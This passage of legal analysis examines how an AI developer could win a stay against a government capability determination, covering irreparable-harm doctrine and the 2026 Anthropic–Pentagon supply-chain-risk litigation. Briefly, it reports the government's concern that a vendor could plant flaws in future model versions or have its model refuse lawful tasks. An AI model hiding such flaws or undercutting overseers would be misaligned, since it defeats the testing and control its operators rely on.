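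*Trump v. Cook* was decided the same way. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged mortgage fraud. The Supreme Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud, and noted that the "sparse record" lacked even the mortgage documents. By five votes to four, the justices let her stay in office because she had not received notice of the charges and a chance to respond. She was entitled at least to some explanation of the evidence, a way to answer it and a deadline for her answer. That right came from the Federal Reserve Act, so Developer A would need to find a similar one in the AI statute, the APA or the Constitution.

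Courts can also suspend an agency's action because the agency explained it poorly. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce ozone pollution that drifts across state borders. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed the plan for 23 states, but other court orders had already removed about half of them. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the same pollution limits still made sense for the remaining states, a conclusion that did not require the justices to settle any question of atmospheric chemistry. Because both sides had strong arguments about harm, the Court based its decision on the likely result on the merits.

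Rushing a finding can make such faults more likely, and the agency generally cannot defend the finding in court with reasons it did not give at the time. Mistakes about the law also suit an early ruling. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have interpreted statutes without deferring to the agency's view. If Congress set the threshold at a model that can "automate most AI research", a court would decide what those words mean, even if it deferred to the Department on the test scores.

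A plaintiff with a good chance on each issue may not have a strong case overall if it must win on all of them. In *American Federation of Teachers v. Bessent* (2025), Judge Julius Richardson of the Fourth Circuit pointed out that such a plaintiff has to multiply its chances. If Developer A had an 80% chance on each of three independent issues, such as its right to sue, the court's jurisdiction and the unlawfulness of the order, its overall chance would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Alternative grounds raise the overall chance, so two independent reasons to strike down the order, each with a 40% chance, give a combined chance of 64%.

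A procedural victory is weak because the government can try again. Roberts said that the injunction in Cook's case did not prevent the President from starting a new removal with proper notice. The Commerce Department might likewise correct its mistake and reissue the order within weeks. Even those weeks could be valuable to a company about to launch a model, and they could be long enough for it to publish the model's weights, which no later order could undo.

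### What the Supreme Court has done with government requests

Since 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly asked the Supreme Court to lift relief lower courts granted against it, and has often succeeded. Some of the Court's orders contain almost no reasoning. In *Noem v. National TPS Alliance* (2025), the Court for the second time let the government end protected status for about 300,000 Venezuelans. It said the legal arguments and relative harms had generally not changed since its first order, in May, and that the same result was appropriate. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had "wordlessly" overridden lower courts that had explained their decisions at length.

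In *Trump v. California*, decided on 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court gave fuller reasons for suspending the injunction against the president's order on elections. The majority thought the states probably had no right to sue yet. It held that the injunction irreparably harmed the government by interfering with the executive branch's internal operations. The government did not have to show that the order itself was lawful, because a mistake about the lower court's jurisdiction was enough.

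Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought the government was contradicting itself. It had argued that the states could not sue because it might never carry out the order, and also that it would suffer irreparable harm if it could not carry it out immediately. Justice Jackson argued that the president suffers no harm when a court stops him from doing something the law does not allow. Their objections have force, because if any interference with the executive counts as irreparable harm, the government satisfies that part of the test in almost every case, and the outcome depends mostly on the merits.

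Developer A could distinguish the ruling. The majority read the election order as requiring nothing of the states, so a stay of the injunction did them no concrete harm. An order to stop using a model affects the company immediately, although whether lost business is irreparable is a separate question. The injunction also prevented officials from starting to prepare new rules, while a stay for Developer A would suspend one finished order.

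The government sometimes loses. In *Cook*, the Supreme Court refused the government's request on the merits alone, without weighing the harms. Three weeks after *Trump v. California*, the Court also left in place the injunction against the Postal Service's rule on ballot envelopes.

These interim rulings bind lower courts only in part. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), the Supreme Court said that its interim orders are not conclusive on the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". Justice Neil Gorsuch went further the next month, in a concurrence in a case about research grants, and treated the reasoning in such orders as precedent. Lower courts must therefore work out what the reasoning was and whether the new case is similar.

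Kennelly found that the Venezuelan orders offered little guidance because the justices had not analysed the stay factors. He also thought the cases differed, since fewer than 4,000 people from Myanmar had the protection, and the government had claimed to be in delicate negotiations with Venezuela but made no such claim about Myanmar. In *Boyle*, by contrast, the justices had applied a brief explanation from an earlier order about the removal of officials to another removal case.

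An unexplained Supreme Court order suspending relief for one AI developer would therefore leave judges in later cases some room to disagree. If the Court explained even briefly why the danger outweighed the developer's loss, lower courts would probably have to follow that reasoning in similar cases, perhaps before any court had decided whether a capability determination was lawful.

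## When a developer's commercial loss counts as irreparable

Even if its legal arguments are strong, Developer A must also show that it will suffer irreparable harm before the court decides the case. Most of what it stands to lose is money, which normally does not count as irreparable harm because a court can award it at the end. But the federal government is immune from most damages claims, so a company that sues it and wins may never recover its losses. Whether those losses count as irreparable then depends largely on how large they are and how well the company can prove them.

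### The strict rule in *Wisconsin Gas*

In the early 1980s, many gas pipeline companies had contracts that made customers pay for a minimum volume of gas even if they took less. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) stopped pipelines from charging customers for the cost of gas they had not taken, and three companies asked for a stay. The companies predicted that customers would buy less, leaving them to pay their own suppliers for gas they could not sell.

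In *Wisconsin Gas Co. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (1985), the D.C. Circuit denied the requested stays and called the requests an abuse of the judicial process. The court held that the harm must be certain and great, so imminent that the company clearly needs immediate relief, and a direct result of the action it is challenging. The company must prove that the harm has already happened and is likely to happen again, or that it is certain to happen soon. The pipelines seeking the stays had not named any supplier that meant to stop dealing with them, and one conceded that a customer was taking more gas than its contract required.

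Courts in Washington, D.C., still quote the "certain" harm standard from *Wisconsin Gas* alongside the "likely" harm standard from *Winter*. "Certain" sounds harder to prove, but the judges in *Wisconsin Gas* used both words. In practice, courts want documents and named customers, and they reject claims that rest on a series of guesses.

A court can deny a stay even to a challenger with a strong case if the harm is not imminent. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. EPA*, Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought the challengers would probably win on at least some of their objections to an environmental rule. He still agreed in October 2024 that they should not get a stay, because they did not have to start compliance work until June 2025. An order that stops Developer A from using its model today easily meets the imminence requirement, but a ban on a release planned for next summer might not.

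The government also has to produce evidence of irreparable harm when it asks for a stay. After a district judge ruled for Kalshi, a company that wanted to sell contracts on election results, the D.C. Circuit (2024) refused to suspend the ruling because the regulator had not shown that it or the public would suffer such harm. The judges invited the regulator to ask again if it found more concrete evidence.

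### When nobody will repay the loss

A financial loss counts as irreparable if it threatens the company's existence, even if the company could later recover the money. The usual example is *Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Commission v. Holiday Tours* (1977), in which the D.C. Circuit protected a sightseeing company that would otherwise have had to stop running its bus tours. This rule would help a start-up with one model and a few months of cash, but not a large developer with several models on sale, unless the government's order covered all of them.

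A large developer would argue that its commercial loss is irreparable because the government's immunity prevents it from recovering damages. The APA allows people to sue federal agencies only for "relief other than money damages". If Developer A obeys an unlawful order for a year, a court can cancel the order but cannot make the Commerce Department pay for the lost sales.

Rao (2022), in *In re NTE Connecticut, LLC*, explained how a commercial loss can be irreparable when a company is about to miss a single opportunity. NTE was developing a gas-fired power station in Killingly, Connecticut, and had won the right to be paid a fixed price for seven years for supplying capacity to the New England grid. On 3 January 2022, FERC cancelled that right because it thought NTE would finish the plant too late. The cancellation also excluded NTE from the next annual auction, on 7 February.

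FERC refused a stay, saying that economic loss is not irreparable, but the D.C. Circuit granted one three days before the auction. Rao reasoned that other generators would have taken NTE's share, that FERC does not generally order a market operator to rerun an auction, and that NTE probably could not have sued anyone for the "millions of dollars" in lost income. She did not need to decide whether the order would have ended the whole project, as NTE claimed.

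The stay lasted less than four weeks. The D.C. Circuit lifted it on 2 March in *In re NTE Connecticut, LLC* (2022) because circumstances had changed. By then NTE had been able to take part in the auction, so even a short stay could protect a company facing a fixed deadline.

The Supreme Court has accepted unrecoverable losses as irreparable harm with much less analysis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a federal health agency banned many evictions. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the majority found that landlords risked irreparable harm because they were losing rent "with no guarantee of eventual recovery". Tenants still owed the rent, but many might never be able to pay it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that the landlords claimed to have lost "thousands of dollars" and that tenants had to pay as much as they could. The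 majority noted that many landlords had modest means but did not ask how large each landlord's loss was.

In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the ozone case at the U.S. Supreme Court, companies and states argued that they would never recover the money they spent complying with the plan. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Grants Stay Suspending EPA’s “Good Neighbor” Emissions-Regulation Plan* noted that the majority accepted this as irreparable harm and that the dissenters did not dispute it. Harvard EELP, an environmental and energy law programme, objected that the majority had not considered when the costs would fall due. In the early years, most power stations only had to run equipment they already owned.

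### Keeping the exception from swallowing the rule

Almost every company that challenges a federal rule loses some money, and almost none can recover it from the government. District judges in Washington, D.C., therefore require the loss to be "significant", "serious" or "severe" as well as unrecoverable. They have repeatedly pointed out that a company could otherwise prove irreparable harm by losing one dollar. Some other courts require less. In the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, unrecoverable compliance costs usually suffice if they are more than trivial.

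The fullest recent answer to how large a loss must be to count as irreparable is *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. WuXi is a Chinese company that researches and manufactures drugs for other firms. In June 2026 the Pentagon put it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". The government argued that WuXi's early losses of millions of dollars were too small to matter to a company with annual revenue of $6.7 billion.

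Chief Judge James Boasberg rejected the government's comparison of the company's losses with its revenue. He required a loss that would damage the business "above and beyond a simple diminution in profits", but held that a company need not express it as a share of revenue. He noted that the D.C. Circuit had once accepted $15.3 million in lost sales without such a calculation. The government had also compared only a few weeks of losses, which were still growing, with a full year of revenue.

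This matters for the largest AI developers, because almost any single loss could look small next to their revenue. But Boasberg did not hold that size is irrelevant, and another judge could still find a few million dollars trivial to such a company.

The argument that government immunity makes a financial loss irreparable is weaker when the company can recover money from the government. If an agency breaks an existing contract, the company can usually sue for damages, so it would have to rely on other losses to show irreparable harm. If the government's action amounts to taking private property, the owner can claim compensation, and courts generally will not block the taking in the meantime. In the European Union, companies can seek damages from EU institutions, which makes a purely financial loss harder to treat as irreparable.

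### Customers, reputation and constitutional rights

Some losses are hard to compensate because nobody can measure them. A developer that loses a customer may also lose years of future orders, and courts often treat damage to a company's reputation as irreparable for the same reason.

WuXi's evidence was unusually specific. Within weeks of the listing, some customers had paused projects, others had moved work to competitors, and one supplier had given written notice that it was suspending shipments. The government replied that several customers had only paused until WuXi came off the list, so a later victory would bring them back. Boasberg disagreed because moving a drug programme can require new tests of the manufacturing process and new filings with the drug regulator. A customer that had paid for this work once was unlikely to pay again to return.

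The pipelines in *Wisconsin Gas* had also predicted how other companies would react, but the pipelines lost on this point. WuXi succeeded because its customers had already reacted, and some had cited the listing as the reason.

Developer A may find it harder to prove damage to its reputation than a business the government has listed as a military company. That listing discourages customers, whereas a finding that a model can automate most AI research could frighten some customers but also advertise the product. Developer A would need evidence that customers were leaving because of the finding.

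A constitutional violation can be irreparable regardless of the financial loss. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a Supreme Court plurality wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is irreparable injury. Developer A could argue that publishing a model's code or weights is speech. Some courts have protected source code on that basis, but the status of weights is unsettled, and a ban on internal use has much less to do with speech. Developer A could also argue that the Department took away its rights without a fair procedure. These arguments work only if the constitutional claim is likely to succeed, and judges often avoid them when a simpler ground is available, as Boasberg did.

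### What Xiaomi and Luokung proved

The Pentagon had used an older version of the same list against two other Chinese technology companies in 2021. It added Xiaomi, then the world's third-largest smartphone maker, on 14 January. An executive order would have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares from 15 March and eventually required them to sell those they held. Judge Rudolph Contreras of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia blocked the restrictions three days before they were due to begin, in *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021).

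Xiaomi gave him several kinds of evidence:

- Its share price had fallen 9.5% by mid-February, wiping about $10 billion off its market value, while the shares of similar companies rose.
- A third of the financing it raised in 2020 came from US markets, so it would have had to replace about $1.5 billion in a year.
- A major European customer had cancelled a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would focus on other brands.
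- Two senior recruits had turned down jobs, and the senior director of corporate finance had resigned, partly because he could no longer receive pay in shares.

Contreras treated the harm to reputation as irreparable in itself. He also found the financial losses large enough to meet any test judges had used. Because Xiaomi could not recover the money from the government, he did not require the company to show that it might go out of business.

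Of the harms listed, the fall in share price is the weakest evidence of lasting damage, and lost contracts and resignations are stronger. A lower share price hurts shareholders directly but hurts the company mainly when it needs to raise money, and prices can recover. Yicai's *WuXi AppTec Rises After Judge Blocks US From Labeling Biotech Firm* (2026) reported that WuXi's shares had risen nearly 83% from their June low within about two months, to their highest level in about five years.

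The government told Judge Contreras that an injunction would put the interests of a company worth nearly $100 billion ahead of national security. He was sceptical because the Pentagon's two-page memo relied on two facts from Xiaomi's annual report: the company invested in 5G and AI, and its chief executive had won a state award for entrepreneurs. The maker of a well-known chilli sauce had won the same award. The government's lawyers could not identify any technology that Xiaomi had transferred to the Chinese state. The Pentagon had also gone almost 20 years without using its power to list such companies.

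Luokung, a Chinese data-processing company, won a similar injunction from the same judge that spring, when a ban on American investors threatened its place on Nasdaq. According to Willkie's *Luokung amends complaint to further challenge US sanctions* (2021), the company alleged that the Pentagon had listed it under the wrong name and corrected the mistake only after the company sued. The Federalist Society's *Injunctions Highlight Challenge Targeting China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* says the Pentagon had five pieces of evidence this time, about Luokung's technology and its partners' links to the Chinese state. The judge found those links too weak. As with Xiaomi, he also held that having technology with military uses was not enough, since almost any Chinese technology company could then be listed.

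Neither case went much further. The Pentagon removed Xiaomi from the list, and Luokung dropped its suit in June after a new executive order let Americans buy its shares again, according to Law360's *Luokung Technology Corp. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2021).

These rulings help Developer A more on harm than on security. The Pentagon had inferred a danger from investments, awards and partners. In WuXi's case, it had misread a report that a fund held 5.32% of its assets in WuXi shares as proof that the fund owned 5.32% of WuXi. A capability determination, by contrast, would normally rest on what the model did in tests. Boasberg also noted that the government had identified no classified intelligence to fill the gaps in its evidence. In an AI case, it might well have some. Irreparable harm also does not guarantee relief, as the D.C. Circuit showed when it refused Anthropic a stay in April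 2026 (Kilpatrick, *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*, 2026).

### What Developer A could lose, and how to prove it

No court is known to have decided which losses from a capability determination are irreparable, so what follows applies the older cases by analogy.

A delayed launch resembles NTE's missed auction, except that no law fixes the launch date. The Department would argue that Developer A can sell the model later. The company's best answer is that models go out of date quickly, so a sale it misses this spring may never happen. It could prove this with signed contracts that customers can cancel if the model is late, forecasts from before the dispute, and figures showing how quickly sales of its earlier models fell when newer ones appeared.

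**A lost lead over rivals.** Courts have accepted lost market share as irreparable, and Contreras expected Xiaomi to lose some as customers moved to its competitors. Developer A would have to identify the rival products and show that customers who switched would stay away. A drug manufacturer showed this easily, but it may be hard for an AI company if customers can change suppliers by editing a few lines of code, because they could return just as easily. Long contracts, or software built around one company's model, would be better evidence that customers would stay away. If the Department restricts every model of similar ability, Developer A may lose sales but keep its lead.

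The loss from idle computing capacity is the easiest to calculate. Suppose Developer A has leased 10,000 processors at $2 an hour and cannot use them for 90 days. It would still pay $43.2 million. But if it could rent them to someone else at $1.50 an hour, the loss would fall to $10.8 million, and it might be close to zero if the company could use them for a permitted model. In *Wisconsin Gas* the judges criticised the pipelines for not showing that they had tried to find other buyers. Developer A should therefore submit its leases and electricity contracts, and evidence that it tried to put the processors to other uses.

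The order also stops Developer A's staff from using the model in internal research. That work has no customers or revenue, so the company would need to show the harm with records of how quickly its teams ran experiments with and without the model. The loss should be measured against the best model the company may still use. Suppose an experiment takes a human expert 100 processor-hours. A model with a compute multiplier of 2.3, the highest that Jaffe and Sherburn measured, would need about 43. If the best permitted model had a multiplier of 1.5, it would need about 67, so the order would add about 23 processor-hours per experiment. Comparing the restricted model with a human would overstate the loss as 57.

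A judge could accept this loss as irreparable, since Boasberg's test covers damage to the business as well as lost profits, and no court can give back lost research time. But the same evidence could defeat the rest of the case, because the more convincingly Developer A proves that its research would slow drastically without the model, the more it supports the Department's finding. Developer A would be safer showing that the model is useful for particular tasks and arguing that the Department misread the statute or skipped a required step.

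**Departing staff.** Xiaomi needed only a few examples of staff losses to help show irreparable harm, and another judge in Washington had accepted similar evidence from TikTok in 2020. The strongest evidence would be resignation letters and refused job offers that mention the order, rather than a general statement that morale is low. Researchers often move between AI companies anyway, so Developer A would need to compare departures before and after the order to show that it had an effect.

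### When the company's own statements hurt it

Executives often play down bad news. If Developer A's chief executive tells investors that the order will have little effect on revenue, the government will quote that to the judge. The statement is especially damaging in a securities filing, because the law forbids companies to mislead investors. Lawyers should check public statements against the sworn evidence before either goes out. If the two honestly differ, the company can explain why. For example, revenue may hold up this quarter while customers decide not to renew next year.

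If Developer A has said that it would not release the model until it had better safeguards, the government can argue that the launch would have been late anyway, so the order caused little of the loss. The company's published risk assessments could support both that argument and the finding itself. The Pentagon built its case against Xiaomi from the company's annual report, and an AI developer publishes far more about the risks of its products than a phone maker does.

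A developer should not hide risks to protect a future lawsuit, and in some states it must publish them. It can reduce the conflict between its risk statements and what it later asks of a court by stating precisely when the risk arises. For example, the statement "This model could help attackers if we released it without controls" is consistent with asking a judge to let 50 vetted employees use the model, but much less consistent with asking for permission to publish the weights.

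### Delay and self-inflicted harm

A delay in suing suggests that the company can bear the harm. In *Fund for Animals v. Frizzell* (1975), the D.C. Circuit counted a 44-day delay against the plaintiffs. In *Citibank v. Citytrust* (1985), a trademark case, the Second Circuit held that a delay of about ten weeks undercut the claim of urgency. Neither court set a deadline, and a company may have a good reason for waiting, such as serious talks with the agency.

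The companies that won their cases moved quickly. WuXi sued the day after its listing appeared in the Federal Register and asked for an injunction 18 days later. Xiaomi sued after 15 days and requested an injunction 19 days later. NTE asked FERC for a stay within a week. Developer A sued on the first day, but it should also request relief promptly, even if it still has little evidence of lost customers. Xiaomi and WuXi both added evidence while their requests were pending.

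Courts also disregard harm that a company brings on itself. In *Caplan v. Fellheimer* (1995), a law firm tried to stop its insurer from settling a claim because it said the settlement would damage its reputation. The Third Circuit refused to treat that damage as irreparable because the firm had bought a policy that let the insurer settle. Similarly, Boasberg suggested in WuXi's case that a company can make a problem look urgent when it controls the timing of its own staff's work, but WuXi could not control when its customers left.

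If Developer A announces a launch date after learning that the Department is about to act, a judge may give little weight to the losses from missing it. The judge may treat losses the same way if the company lays off staff before it needs to, or withdraws a model when the order covers only a more powerful version. The company should also apply for any exemption the Department offers, because a judge may ask why if it doesn't.

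A developer that voluntarily limited its sales at the government's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol, would struggle to attribute the loss to a government order unless it could show that the request was really a threat.

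## The Anthropic cases: one dispute, two courts, opposite interim rulings

The closest precedent for Developer A's lawsuit is a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon that began in early 2026. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each finding in a different court. A judge in California suspended one finding on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other.

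### How a contract dispute became a security finding

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the Pentagon did not appear to object to those terms before the dispute. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

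That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and might collect much more information about Americans than its users intended. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

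Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the two formal findings.

The statutes he used, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, let the Pentagon exclude a supplier because somebody might tamper with its products. Section 3252 applies to national security systems, such as those that command forces or process intelligence, and Anthropic could challenge the finding under that section in a district court. Under section 4713, the Pentagon barred Anthropic from supplying it directly or as a subcontractor. Challenges under that section go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. In the California district court,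 it also challenged the two social media announcements.

### The injunction in California

Anthropic asked Judge Rita Lin for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. She went directly to the injunction so that both sides had time to submit evidence, and still ruled within 17 days. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its AI supplier and stop using Claude. But she thought Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the government had broken the law by going further:

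- The government had retaliated against Anthropic for public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. Emil Michael, an under secretary who had led many of the negotiations, wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence before the government acted. It first saw Michael's memo in the government's court filings.
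- Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system. A company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description.
- Hegseth had not properly considered milder measures, as the statute requires. The risk assessment also came from Michael, although the Pentagon's own rules assign it to the under secretary for intelligence.
- The stated reasons looked like a pretext. The day after Hegseth signed the finding, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

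Lin treated the constitutional violations as irreparable harm in themselves, and Anthropic did not have to show that it had actually stopped speaking out. She also had evidence of lost business. Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed, over 100 business customers had contacted the company with concerns, and its chief financial officer expected the company to lose between hundreds of millions and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could never recover that money from the government.

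The government mainly countered that a hostile supplier might sabotage a model inside national security systems. Lin gave that risk no weight because her order did not require anyone to keep Claude on those systems. She set the bond at $100.

The injunction barred 17 agencies from carrying out the president's ban and the Pentagon from enforcing Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 finding. In a separate order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) used section 705 to stay the effective date of Hegseth's two measures. Both had taken effect weeks earlier, so this is another example of a judge applying section 705 to an action already in force.

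Lin delayed her orders for seven days so that the government could go to the Ninth Circuit. The government appealed on 2 April but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

### The refusal in Washington

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to stay the section 4713 finding. Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April, without a recorded dissent. Their *Order* (2026) said that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" on which they had found little helpful precedent. They therefore did not consider whether Anthropic was likely to win, and began with the harm.

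Anthropic had argued that it was losing constitutional rights as well as money, but the judges considered its interests "primarily financial". They reasoned that a hearing before the exclusion would have mattered to the company only as a way to keep its contracts, and that Anthropic had not shown that the Pentagon had silenced it during the case.

The judges were also unsure how much money Anthropic would lose. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had publicly said that the finding would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He had also told staff that the public saw the company as heroes and that its app had reached second in the App Store. The judges used both statements against the company, but still accepted that it would probably suffer some irreparable harm because it had no way to recover its losses.

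The judges weighed the military's needs during an active conflict on the other side. A stay, they wrote, would make the military keep dealing with a supplier it did not want. The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for updates to Claude, and the two had recently disagreed about whether the existing terms allowed certain operations. The judges contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with having a court manage how the military obtains vital technology in wartime. They concluded that the balance favoured the government, without deciding whether 41 U.S.C. § 1327, the provision on judicial review, allows a stay at all.

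Anthropic got a faster schedule, with oral argument on 19 May, but the decision still came 200 days after the company sued. In early March the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. On that timetable, staff would have finished the removal about three weeks before the court decided whether the exclusion was lawful.

In the meantime, civilian agencies could keep buying Claude under Lin's injunction, while the Pentagon could keep excluding it under section 4713. If the Commerce Department relied on two statutes against Developer A, the company might likewise have to win in two courts before it could use its model again.

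### How the two courts finally ruled

On 27 August, Lin gave Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling without a trial, on all but one of its claims. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains that the government's case had changed since March. Michael had told her that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not dispute this.

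The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. It now argued that it could not trust Anthropic because the company might plant flaws in a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests every version and decides whether to install it.

The judge rejected one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for some agencies on individual claims, mostly because they had taken no final action against Anthropic. She concluded that the company was entitled to vacatur of the Pentagon's measures and a permanent injunction. The government asked for a seven-day pause, but she refused because it had followed her preliminary injunction for five months without showing any harm.

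The D.C. Circuit ruled the other way on 25 September, by two votes to one. Katsas, joined by Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* adds that the majority also found no constitutional violation and thought balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility.

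Much of the disagreement was about the verbs in Section 4713, which covers the risk that someone will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to "deny" or disrupt its operation. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to allow it. Under that reading, the section addresses "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

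Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was concerned with deliberate, deceptive subversion. She wrote that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk simply for being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case, shares her concern.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with Lin's ruling, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major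 cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

### Why the interim rulings differed

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under challenge | The president's ban, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 finding | The section 4713 finding |
| Likelihood of success | Decided first, for Anthropic | Not considered |
| Main harm to Anthropic | Constitutional, reputational and financial | Financial |
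| Effect of relief on the Pentagon | It could still drop Claude | It would have to keep dealing with Anthropic |
| Interim ruling | Injunction and section 705 stay | Stay refused, case expedited |

The two courts disagreed most sharply about what relief would require of the Pentagon. Lin's order left it free to stop using Claude by any lawful means. The D.C. Circuit assumed that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with Anthropic, but a stay only suspends a finding and doesn't order anyone to buy anything. The Pentagon could probably still have ended its own contracts under ordinary procurement rules.

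The D.C. Circuit's concern is more convincing for subcontractors, because the Pentagon has less control over which tools its contractors choose. The Pentagon later told Lin that ordinary rules would not deal with that problem. She was not persuaded, because those rules appeared to cover subcontractors and the Pentagon had not raised the point when it made its decision.

The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin was reviewing a ban that covered even agencies with no role in national security, and an announcement that government lawyers admitted had no basis in any statute. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers, which looks much more like a normal use of government power. Lin's injunction may have weakened Anthropic's request in the D.C. Circuit by removing the most serious threats to its business, though the D.C. Circuit did not mention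 this.

The sequence in which each court considered the parts of the test also mattered. Lin first decided that the government had probably violated the Constitution, which made the injury irreparable and gave the public an interest in stopping the violation. The D.C. Circuit never reached the merits, so it had no reason to discount the Pentagon's interest in enforcing its order on the ground that the order might be unlawful.

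Courts may refuse interim relief without deciding whether the applicant is likely to succeed, as Roberts did in the Navy sonar case. But likely success, which the D.C. Circuit skipped, is one of the two most important factors in the stay test under *Nken*. When a court skips it, a judge can vote to refuse a stay to an applicant she later sides with, as Henderson did when she joined the refusal in April and sided with Anthropic in September.

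Anthropic probably would not have won a stay even if the D.C. Circuit had considered the merits in April, since two of the three judges later ruled against it. The wording of the statute before them, section 4713, helped the government because it requires only a risk from "any person", while section 3252, the statute in the other case, requires a risk from an "adversary".

The Pentagon's motive also mattered less to Katsas's panel than to Lin. At the May argument, Katsas suggested setting aside "all the crazy rhetoric" because the Pentagon would still worry that Claude was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Lin treated that rhetoric as direct evidence of retaliation. The courts do conflict on this point, because a statute's wording cannot excuse a First Amendment violation.

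### The best argument on each side

Anthropic's best argument is that the government's reading has no clear limit. Software companies routinely restrict how customers use their products. If a company can become a security risk by openly refusing to change its terms, the government can threaten almost any supplier that bargains hard. The Pentagon could also simply have bought from someone else, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. A stay would therefore have done the government little harm while the court decided the case.

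The government's best argument is that it can worry about relying on a supplier without proving bad intent. If soldiers depend on Claude, it matters whether the model will refuse a lawful task, and the same company will make future versions. Axios reported that Sharon Swingle, representing the government, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

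Lin's point about testing only partly answers that concern, because tests cannot rule out behaviour that appears only in situations nobody tried. The government could have made this argument with evidence, but it gave her none showing that its tests would miss a planted flaw.

The government's argument supports switching suppliers better than it supports telling every military contractor to cut all ties with Anthropic. Anthropic's position is strong against the wider bans but weaker against the Pentagon's own exclusion, since the company agrees that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The hard question is whether the Pentagon may label a company a security risk in order to switch.

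### What carries over to a capability determination

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was too capable to be safe. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" but complained that Anthropic would not let him use all of them. A capability determination would start from the opposite concern, that the model can do too much. These cases therefore give no direct guidance on how to weigh a developer's losses against a possible catastrophe, and the analysis that follows is by analogy.

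The D.C. Circuit's main reason for refusing a stay depended on the government being a customer. Developer A is fighting a regulator, and a stay would let it run its own model on its own computers without requiring any official to buy or use it. The "unwanted vendor" argument therefore wouldn't apply, unless the finding's only effect is that agencies stop buying the model. The Commerce Department would need a different harm to weigh against Developer A's, and it would probably argue that the model endangers the public.

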